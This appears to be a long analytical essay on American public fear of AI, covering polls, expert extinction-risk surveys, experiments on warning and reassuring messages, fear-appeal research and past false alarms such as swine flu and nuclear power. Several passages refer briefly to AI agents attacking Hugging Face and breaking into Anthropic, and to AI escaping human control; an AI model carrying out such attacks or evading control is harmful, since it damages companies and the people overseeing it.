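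People may sincerely believe that extinction is likely without worrying about it much. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in 10 of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two, and they made up a quarter of all voters polled. Perhaps they don't really believe what they told the pollster, or they think that extinction is far off or that no politician can do anything about it. A voter who can't pay the rent may also put that first, whatever he believes about the distant future. Whatever the reason, a large share of the people who say they worry about extinction are not preoccupied by it.

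### Slowing down and trusting the companies

In September, Quinnipiac gave Americans four options for what AI companies should do. The largest group, 47 percent, wanted them to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, because most think the country needs it to compete and expect it to help medicine.

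Support for a halt looks greater when a survey doesn't offer slowing down as an answer. When Public First asked whether to pause AI development or continue it, 48 percent chose to pause and 31 percent chose to continue. Some of the 48 percent would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

Most people say they would accept slower AI development for the sake of safety. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In a separate Ipsos poll for Reuters, 73 percent said developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But it is easy to accept a delay in a poll, and these questions did not mention a specific drawback, such as a medicine that arrives three years later.

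Part of the fear is distrust of the people in charge. Nearly three quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac in September that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Only 3 percent trusted them a lot. In March, 5 percent thought that the people leading AI development represented their interests. Gottfried and colleagues found similar distrust of the government, with 67 percent having little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively.

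This distrust is a problem both for Huang, who tells people not to worry, and for Amodei, who warns them, because most people don't trust executives like them. People may still believe a warning from an executive they distrust if it seems to go against his interests. Distrust also makes it harder to remove the fear by explaining the technology, because a person can understand how AI works and still doubt the motives of whoever controls it.

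Party makes less difference than it does on many issues. In Pew's June survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited, according to Roser. The gap was much wider for strong feelings in Quinnipiac's March poll, where 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were "very concerned". Kahan's work on values suggests treating agreement across camps as somewhat better evidence than alarm in only one. By that standard, it is notable that 54 percent of Republicans told Ipsos the government was doing too little to regulate AI, since their party usually wants less regulation.

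### Whether fear follows events

The attack on Hugging Face became public in July, Anthropic's break-ins followed two weeks later, and the companies' own warnings came in September. If news like this strongly affected people's fear, that fear should have risen between spring and autumn.

In March, 55 percent of adults polled by Quinnipiac expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. When Quinnipiac asked the same question in September, the figure was 53 percent. The second poll interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. March's margin was 3.3 points. The margin for the difference between the two polls is √(3.3² + 3.5²), or about 4.8 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about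 3, and a large increase is very unlikely.

Other comparisons also show little movement. In February, 63 percent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in the AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent thought it was developing too fast, though the two polls offered different answer choices. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who said AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since March, but chance alone could produce a 3-point rise in samples of about 1,300.

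Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in both rounds of its survey, which detects change better than drawing two separate samples. The share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative went from 42 to 39 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The interviews ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI told the public that its agents were responsible, so they show that opinion was steady just before the announcement but not how people reacted to it.

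Quinnipiac's question is also poorly suited to detecting a reaction, because it asks about day-to-day life, which an attack on a platform for software developers hardly affects for most people. The question about human survival would be a better test, but Quinnipiac did not ask it in March. The nearest earlier one dates from May 2023, when 54 percent thought AI would threaten humanity and 31 percent thought it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). People who expected both had to pick one, so the 54 percent isn't comparable with the 73 percent who were concerned in 2026.

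Fear of AI has risen sharply twice, neither time after an accident. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. ChatGPT had come out just before this period, and during it Musk and others called for a six-month pause in AI development. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, before there was any news of agents attacking Hugging Face. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good fell by 4, so much of the increase may have come from people forming an opinion for the first time.

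Most of the fear was already there before Amodei and the others spoke out in September, so people can't have copied most of it from them. Earlier warnings, like those of 2023, may have had more influence.

Overall concern about AI in Pew's U.S. surveys has barely changed since 2023, but the trend differs by age. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 percent. No incident explains this divergence. Work may be part of the reason, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years, and they have most of their careers ahead of them.

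### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked the same question in 2025, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 percent in South Korea.

People in all these countries can use much the same AI systems, and an AI that escaped human control would threaten Koreans as much as Americans. That danger therefore can't explain a threefold difference in concern. The difference could reflect other dangers that vary by country, such as how hard it is for a worker who loses a job to find another, or it could reflect news coverage of AI and trust in government. Either way, the level of fear in one country is weak evidence of how likely the worst outcomes are.

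### How experts compare

Pew put many of the same questions to experts in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the second half of 2024, it surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Among the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Fifteen percent of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51 percent of the public. Job losses were expected by 39 percent of the experts and 64 percent of the public.

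More than half of the public and more than half of the experts worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and far fewer in either group worried that it would go too far. The experts were optimistic, but they evidently did not believe that AI would be safe if left alone.

No survey can show whether fear of AI's worst outcomes is warranted, so the gap between the public and the experts is not a measure of the public's error. When Slovic compared experts with the public, he could check both against the number of people each hazard killed in a year. Nobody has a count like that for these outcomes. The experts know more about the technology, but they also chose to work on it, and many earn their living from it. Somebody who found AI frightening in 2015 was less likely to become an AI researcher, and so less likely to be in Pew's sample.

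Experts can be optimistic about AI and still see a serious chance of disaster. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About two thirds thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance at 10 percent or more.

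A researcher who answers 5 percent would count as concerned in Quinnipiac's poll and as unconcerned in The Argument's. Differences in how concern is measured could explain much of the apparent gap between a frightened public and calm researchers. Americans in public polls mostly choose between words such as "somewhat" and "very", while researchers give percentages, and nobody knows what percentage people have in mind when they call themselves somewhat concerned.

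Experts also disagree widely with one another. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The specialists' median estimate was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was about 0.4 percent, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. The superforecasters earned their record on other subjects, so it may not carry over to this one. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which both groups had thought unlikely.

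All three studies of experts predate the incidents of 2026, so they show what specialists thought before AI agents had attacked a real company.

### Whether knowledge removes the fear

Many people who want to calm the public assume that people fear AI because they don't understand it, and that better information would remove the fear. Researchers who study public attitudes to science call this the deficit model. The gap between experts and the public seems to support it, and so do the views of people who use AI often. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 29 percent of heavy users.

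The details fit the model less well. Heavy users were about as pessimistic as non-users about privacy (69 and 68 percent negative) and jobs (57 and 58 percent). But heavy users expected more good from AI. In education, 44 percent of them thought its impact would be positive, compared with 14 percent of non-users. If using AI changes people's minds at all, it seems to make them expect more benefits without reducing some of their main fears.

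Using AI may not change people's minds about it, since people who already like AI are more likely to use it. The Annenberg survey compared users with non-users at a single point in time, so it can't show whether using AI changed their views. Neither can Chapman University's survey, which also found that heavy users worry less.

Quinnipiac's March poll sorted people by how much they felt they knew about AI:

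| Feel they know about AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Expect more harm than good | Expect more good than harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50 percent | 79 percent | 54 percent | 40 percent |
| A good amount | 39 percent | 83 percent | 53 percent | 40 percent |
| Just some | 35 percent | 83 percent | 55 percent | 33 percent |
| Hardly anything | 31 percent | 70 percent | 61 percent | 22 percent |

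Strong concern rises with knowledge, the reverse of what the deficit model predicts. The 19-point gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to be chance, even though those two groups had only about 200 or 250 people each. But the people who felt they knew least were the most likely to expect more harm than good, as the model predicts. People who follow AI closely seem to have stronger feelings in both directions, since they were also the most likely to be "very excited".

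These answers are a weak test of how knowledge relates to concern, because people rated their own knowledge. A college degree is a more objective measure, and it made almost no difference, with 39 percent of graduates and 38 percent of everyone else very concerned. Growing familiarity with AI has not reduced public concern either. Gallup found that the share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 70 percent in 2026. The share who think it does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026.

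For science in general, the deficit model holds, but only weakly. *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures* (Allum et al., 2008) combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more scientific facts tended to have more favorable attitudes to science, but that knowledge could account for very little of the variation in attitudes.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested knowledge of AI directly in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* and found that people who understood AI less were typically more willing to use it. They argue that this is because AI seems magical to someone who doesn't know how it works, especially when it does something that appears to need human qualities, like writing a poem or comforting a friend. A person who knows that the program is predicting words from patterns in text is less impressed. For tasks that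 don't seem especially human, such as analyzing test results, the pattern reversed.

The people who knew less about AI tended to see it as less capable, less ethical and more frightening, yet they were keener to use it, because people can feel awe and fear together. This partly supports the deficit model, since greater knowledge went with less fear. But education may not speed up the spread of AI, because learning how AI works might make people both less frightened of it and, for some uses, less interested in it.

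## What experiments show about warning and reassuring people

Experiments can show whether warnings make people afraid. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, then ask them all the same questions. The groups differ only by chance beforehand, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the messages must be the cause. A survey can't show this, because the people who pay attention to warnings may have been worried already.

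### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics such as Lennard say that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

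In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated the dangers and benefits of AI. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within 10 years, and how much impact it would have.

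The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of the immediate risks should have fallen. Compared with the control group, those ratings changed as follows:

| How people rated immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
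|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

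A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a result seriously if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses, so even with no effect, three or four on average would have fallen below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

Six of the seven changes are increases. The one decrease, in the second experiment, just missed the threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The 95 percent interval calculated from that experiment's figures runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely there. Britons may have reacted differently from Americans, but the decrease could easily be due to chance.

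This is good evidence against the claim that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about present harms. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes cautiously said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

However, participants did not have to choose between the two dangers. They could rate both at 9 out of 10, whereas a newspaper has only one front page and a regulator has limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, political agendas and regulators' attention. The result therefore does not refute critics' complaints about governments and newspapers.

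*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions one version of their complaint, that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment made people worry more about extinction. Hype and fear would then rise together even if fear did nothing to cause the hype. The paper accepts, however, that technology executives could distract from present harms by fighting regulation and offering to regulate themselves instead.

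### Which warnings move people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which warnings would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, drawn at random from a list of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and messages about extinction came last.

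Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and advocacy organizations, concluded that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their ranking of messages can't show this, because a message can rank last and still move people, and they had no control group that saw no message. Hoes and Gilardi did have a control group, and found that headlines about extinction raised concern about catastrophe. Both results could be right, because a person may come to think a catastrophe is more likely and still not sign a petition about it.

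Newcomers to the subject seem the easiest to alarm. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended an event at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before and after the event, they estimated the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the topic beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

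The audience chose to attend and there was no control group, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. It still suggests that newcomers may adopt a speaker's estimate, as in the example of fear copied from Amodei.

Campaigners have also begun to use the attack on Hugging Face in their warnings. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested warnings on focus groups of liberals and conservatives. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the case for safety rules that worked with both sides began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to the attack, and ended with possible future catastrophes. If that is right, warnings about present harms can introduce warnings about distant ones rather than compete with them. But focus groups are small, and Engagious did not compare people randomly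 assigned to different messages.

### Frightening messages in general

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly about health. They call such a message a fear appeal if it describes the harm that will come to people who don't do what it recommends. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and about 27,000 people. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the recommended direction, with an effect size of d = 0.29. The measure is

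d = (mean of the group that saw the frightening message − mean of the comparison group) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation is how widely individual people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.29 puts the average person who saw the frightening message above about 61 percent of the comparison group. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. Fear appeals therefore work, but most of the variation between people has other causes.

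Some psychologists had predicted that very frightening messages would do worse than moderate ones because people would look away. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for this, and no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. They also tested three predictions from terror management theory, which says that reminders of death make people defensive, and found no support for any of them. This weakens Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation for why extinction messages did poorly, which relies partly on that theory.

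*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which critics such as Kok and colleagues say that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. There is little evidence on how fear appeals affect behavior. An earlier meta-analysis by Peters and colleagues found an effect on behavior of only 0.11, which could have been chance because it was based on eight comparisons.

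Frightening messages may also persuade people for reasons other than fear. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured whether anyone felt afraid. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) explains that the studies compared people who saw more frightening content with people who saw less, and the first group did not necessarily feel more afraid. A leaflet about lung cancer might persuade a calm reader by telling him something he did not know.

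### When people can do little about the danger

Fear appeals work better if they also assure people that the recommended action works or that they are able to carry it out. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages with such an assurance had an effect size of 0.43, which puts the average person who received one above about two thirds of the comparison group. Frightening messages without one were less effective but did not backfire.

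Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analyzed 158 comparisons with almost 20,000 people. Fear appeals were more effective when they told people that the recommended action works, but telling people that they were capable of taking it made no detectable difference. A tetanus leaflet should therefore explain that the vaccine prevents tetanus, and need not spend much space on how easy it is to get vaccinated.

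This is a problem for anyone warning about loss of control over AI, because people can't protect themselves from it individually, as they can from a disease by getting a vaccine. People who give up chatbots are no safer from an agent somebody else is running. All they can do is vote, sign a petition or write to a politician, which helps only if enough other people do the same and the resulting law works.

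Suppose someone thinks a law would have a 50 percent chance of preventing a disaster, and that writing a letter has a one in a million chance of getting the law passed. The letter then has a one in two million chance of preventing the disaster. If a campaigner convinces them that the law is certain to work, that chance only rises to one in a million. They may now tell a pollster that they support the law, but they still have little reason to write.

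This could help explain why most voters who think extinction likely don't count AI among their most important issues. But it can't fully explain political behavior, because millions of people vote even though one vote almost never decides an election. They may vote out of duty or to show which side they are on, and a campaign about AI could appeal to the same motives.

Having a way to respond to a threat on their own can also lead people away from politics. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with political action. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility. A warning about jobs might therefore rank first in a message test but lead people to take a course instead of signing a petition.

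### Reassurance and the admission of risk

One way to reassure people about AI is to let them use it. *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) tested this in a randomized experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. Using generative AI made people more positive about it and did not make them feel more at risk from it. Annenberg's comparison of users with non-users could not establish that use has these effects.

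The same people also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Experience of AI can therefore make people like it more without making them want less government protection from its effects, although support for social policy does not necessarily mean support for AI safety rules.

Another way to reassure people is to tell them that AI will help workers. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered an experiment in June 2026 that comes close to testing this. They planned to show each of 1,500 people one of three videos, which explain how technology can raise workers' productivity and wages, how it can replace workers, or an unrelated idea in economics. Participants would then answer questions about AI regulation, among other things. The registration contains no results.

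None of these experiments involves an AI company admitting or denying a danger. The closest evidence comes from research on communication about vaccines and nuclear power. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, gave British adults either a persuasive text or a balanced one. The balanced text covered risks as well as benefits, described the uncertainties and corrected likely misunderstandings.

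When the topic was COVID-19 vaccines, people rated the trustworthiness of the persuasive text at 5.28 on a seven-point scale and the balanced one at 5.39, a difference small enough to be chance, and they were equally willing to be vaccinated after reading either. When the topic was a new nuclear power plant, the persuasive text won more support even though readers trusted it less, so anyone who wanted the plant built would have had a reason to publish it.

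People who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text more than the one-sided persuasive text, and the balanced text also made them less angry. Only people with extremely favorable views of the vaccines, about 14 percent of the sample, trusted the persuasive text slightly more.

Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes experiments by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues with more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans. When people read an open account of a COVID-19 vaccine's drawbacks, they became less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make them more willing either, and it lowered their trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

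The experiments give some support to both sides of the AI dispute. Huang is right that talking about a danger can put people off a technology. But reassurance doesn't reliably win them over, and it can reduce trust immediately, before anything has gone wrong.

It isn't clear that any of these findings apply to AI companies, which, unlike health authorities, have shares to sell. When Amodei admits that his product could be dangerous, some listeners will think he is being honest and others will suspect him of advertising how powerful it is. Researchers could test which reaction is more common by showing people the same admission from a company, a government agency and a university.

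### From a single message to real life

Participants in these experiments typically read one message and answer questions soon afterwards. Outside an experiment, a person may hear both warnings like Amodei's and replies like Huang's repeatedly for years. The effect of a single message might fade within days, or repeated messages might add up to a much larger effect than any experiment has measured. By 2024 most people, including those in control groups, had also heard something about the dangers of AI, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of reading five more headlines rather than the effect of the first warnings.

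People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to their behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved people's attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

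Most participants in the AI experiments were American, including 86 percent of Hoes and Gilardi's. Exceptions include a survey experiment on AI and jobs by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who questioned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A warning may work differently in a country like South Korea, where far fewer people are already worried. Hoes and Gilardi also finished their work two years before AI agents attacked a real company. Headlines about a disaster may be more convincing now that people can think of a real example.

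### Claims that still need a test

None of these experiments tests Huang's main claims about the harm done by fear, which are that frightening forecasts put young people off college and drive away investment in safety. Researchers could test the first claim by showing such forecasts to a random group of school-leavers and checking a year later who had enrolled, though they would have to consider whether it was ethical to risk putting anyone off.

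Syharat, Zaghi and Motaref (2026), in *The guarded engagement loop*, propose another way fear could do harm. Someone who thinks AI is risky may tell it little about his task and give up after one poor answer. He then gets worse results, which he takes as proof that the system is unreliable. A lawyer who leaves out the facts of a case, for example, will get general advice of little use to her. The idea is plausible, but they offer it as a theory for others to test. If the facts are confidential, the lawyer may also be right to accept less useful advice.

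People who defend public fear of AI often say that it makes companies more careful. Experiments on individual readers can't test this claim, which depends on how companies respond to public pressure.

The most important untested claim is that calming the public now will cost trust later if there is an accident. Testing it would take four groups. Half the participants would read a company's assurance that its AI is safe, and the other half would read its admission that accidents could happen. Half of each group would then read about an accident, and everyone would rate their trust in the company from 0 to 100. The results might look like this:

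| What the company said | Trust if no accident follows | Trust after an accident | Loss of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our AI is safe" | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| "Accidents could happen" | 50 | 45 | 5 |

In this invented example, reassurance gains the company 5 points as long as nothing goes wrong. After an accident, the reassuring company loses 15 points more than the candid one and ends up 10 points behind. The claim would be wrong if the real losses turned out to be equal, which could happen if people blamed both companies for the accident and forgot what either had said beforehand.

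The result might also depend on how much people trusted the source beforehand. Nearly three quarters of Americans already have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a broken assurance from them might only confirm that distrust. Government agencies and independent testers could have more trust to lose if they also reassured the public. Reassurances about earlier technologies have failed, but nobody can rerun those cases to see whether the public would have been more forgiving of a more candid official.

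## How public fears of earlier technologies turned out

Fear is evidence of danger only if people fear dangerous technologies more often than harmless ones. We can check whether they do by looking at what people feared in the past. Critics of regulation say the record is full of false alarms. To test this claim, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases in which somebody had accused a government of regulating a minor or nonexistent danger. They agreed with the accusation in only four.

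### Sorting 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner list all the cases and explain the method in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The researchers searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a handful of books and reports, including an early edition of the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997). A later edition opens with the Mencken remark about imaginary hobgoblins that Andreessen also quotes.

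A case had to meet two conditions to count as a false alarm. A regulator must have acted against the suspected danger, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence" that the danger was not there. On the scale they used, which comes from the United Nations' climate panel, that means at least 67 percent. For the evidence, they relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national agencies, then on journal articles. They sorted the cases as follows:

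| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Second-hand smoke and breast cancer |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

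The list also included global warming and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, because someone had once called each a false alarm. Both dangers are real, so people who compile lists of false alarms can be as wrong as the people they accuse of raising them.

Four cases out of 88 is 4.5 percent, but this figure depends heavily on what happens to the doubtful cases.

| Way of counting | False alarms | Cases counted | Share |
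|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and colleagues' own count | 4 | 88 | 4.5 percent |
| Only the cases they judged real or false | 4 | 32 | 12.5 percent |
| The same, plus the 11 unregulated alarms as false | 15 | 43 | 35 percent |
| All unsettled and unregulated cases as false | 47 | 88 | 53 percent |

The last row rests on an extreme assumption, since some of the unsettled dangers will surely prove real. But the range is so wide that the 4.5 percent means little by itself.

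Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of the study but criticized its execution. He argued that Hansen and colleagues had called many very uncertain risks real, for example by treating cautious official assumptions about exposure as measurements and statistical associations as proven causes. Their list does count Love Canal as a real risk, although Kuran and Sunstein write that nobody has proved a significant danger there. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they stand by the main finding.

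The rules also make it hard for a case to qualify as a false alarm. Proving that something is harmless can take decades, and until then the case stays in the "jury is still out" category. In 1959, Americans became afraid of cranberries treated with a weedkiller suspected of causing cancer. A later book on such scares counts this as a false alarm, but Hansen and colleagues call it unsettled.

The European Environment Agency, a body of the European Union, published Hansen and Tickner's account in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a report that argues for more precaution. The agency's first report on the subject, in 2001, contained 14 case studies, all about warnings that governments had ignored. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. The second report was partly meant to fill this gap, according to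 its introduction. It has one chapter on false alarms, followed by nine on health hazards, such as leaded petrol and tobacco smoke, where action came too late.

The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental campaigners, called the 2013 report "highly political" in an article on Cambridge Network. It objected that, under these rules, a scare can count as a false alarm only if a regulator acted on it. The agency's sympathies don't make the classification wrong, and the original study appeared in an academic journal six years earlier. Those sympathies are a better reason to doubt the report's claim that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, because the editors and their advisers picked the cases and nobody counted ignored warnings the way false alarms were counted.

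### Mistakes by officials and mistakes by the public

Hansen and colleagues counted mistakes by regulators, which can happen without any public fear. In 1971 the U.S. Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a plant disease to return. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener, because it caused cancer in rats. Public reluctance played a large part in only one of the four false alarms, the one over food treated with radiation to kill germs.

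The costliest of the four cases began in January 1976, when a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers in New Jersey and killed one. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, and he asked Congress for $135 million. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people got the vaccine before officials stopped the program over a possible link to a rare nerve disease, which had killed six people by mid-December.

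The vaccination wasn't a bad decision just because the experts were wrong about the flu. A precaution is worthwhile when the probability of the harm exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. The flu epidemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine would have prevented a repeat, its initial cost of $135 million was justified by a probability above about 3.5 percent. The final cost, including lawsuits over side effects, was over $200 million, which raises the threshold to a little over 5 percent. The experts had reason to think an epidemic was more likely than that, because they knew of no new strain that had failed to cause one. It might still have been better to make the vaccine but hold it until people began to fall ill, as one adviser suggested, though his colleagues thought distribution would then take too long.

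The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to measuring how often public alarm is right. With decades of hindsight, he judged 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had collected. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he found 18 valid warnings and 13 false ones. This list is more useful than the list of 88 because its compiler did not start with cases that somebody had called false. Still, the 31 are not a random sample, and they include only alarms that became public issues. If they were a random sample of all such controversies, the true share of valid warnings would probably lie between 41 and 74 percent.

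Mazur also looked for clues that people could have used at the time to tell which warnings were valid. Warnings were more often true if they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than if they came from officials or citizens' groups. They were also more often true if they appeared when the news was not already full of health scares. The amount of hype was unrelated to whether a warning was true, so exaggerated news coverage is a poor reason to dismiss or believe one.

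### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best-known example of a technology that people fear more than its safety record warrants. Our World in Data, a research group in Oxford, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths, mostly through air pollution, for every terawatt-hour of electricity, which is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. It estimates about three deaths for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. The nuclear figure includes deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

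Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll vary widely, because a cancer caused by a small dose of radiation looks like any other cancer. But even if accidents at nuclear plants had killed 60,000 people, the rate would be 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, since the plants have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours in total. That is about a fifth of the rate for gas and a fortieth of the rate for coal.

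Slovic's respondents, who ranked nuclear power as the greatest of 30 risks, could still reply that the worst accident has not happened yet. That argument was stronger in the 1970s, when there were few years of experience to judge by, than it is after Chernobyl, where the reactor that exploded lacked the containment building that most Western reactors have.

Fear of nuclear power also did harm. After the Fukushima accident Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors, and it shut the last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures after 2011 cost the country between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Most of that was the cost of deaths from air pollution, because coal plants ran more to replace the lost electricity. In Japan, officials attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the stress and disruption of the evacuation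 and its aftermath, far more than they attribute to radiation. Many of those who died were old people who had been moved out of hospitals and nursing homes. Some evacuation was reasonable when nobody knew how bad the accident would get, so not all of these deaths can be blamed on fear.

Hansen and Tickner put nuclear power among the cases where critics considered only part of the risk. They argue that Americans stopped building reactors mainly for financial reasons. By September 1974, more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, 57 of 191 planned or unfinished plants faced delays of a year or more, and electricity companies had canceled a few. Fourteen months later, the companies had deferred 122 and canceled nine. Inflation had made loans expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast.

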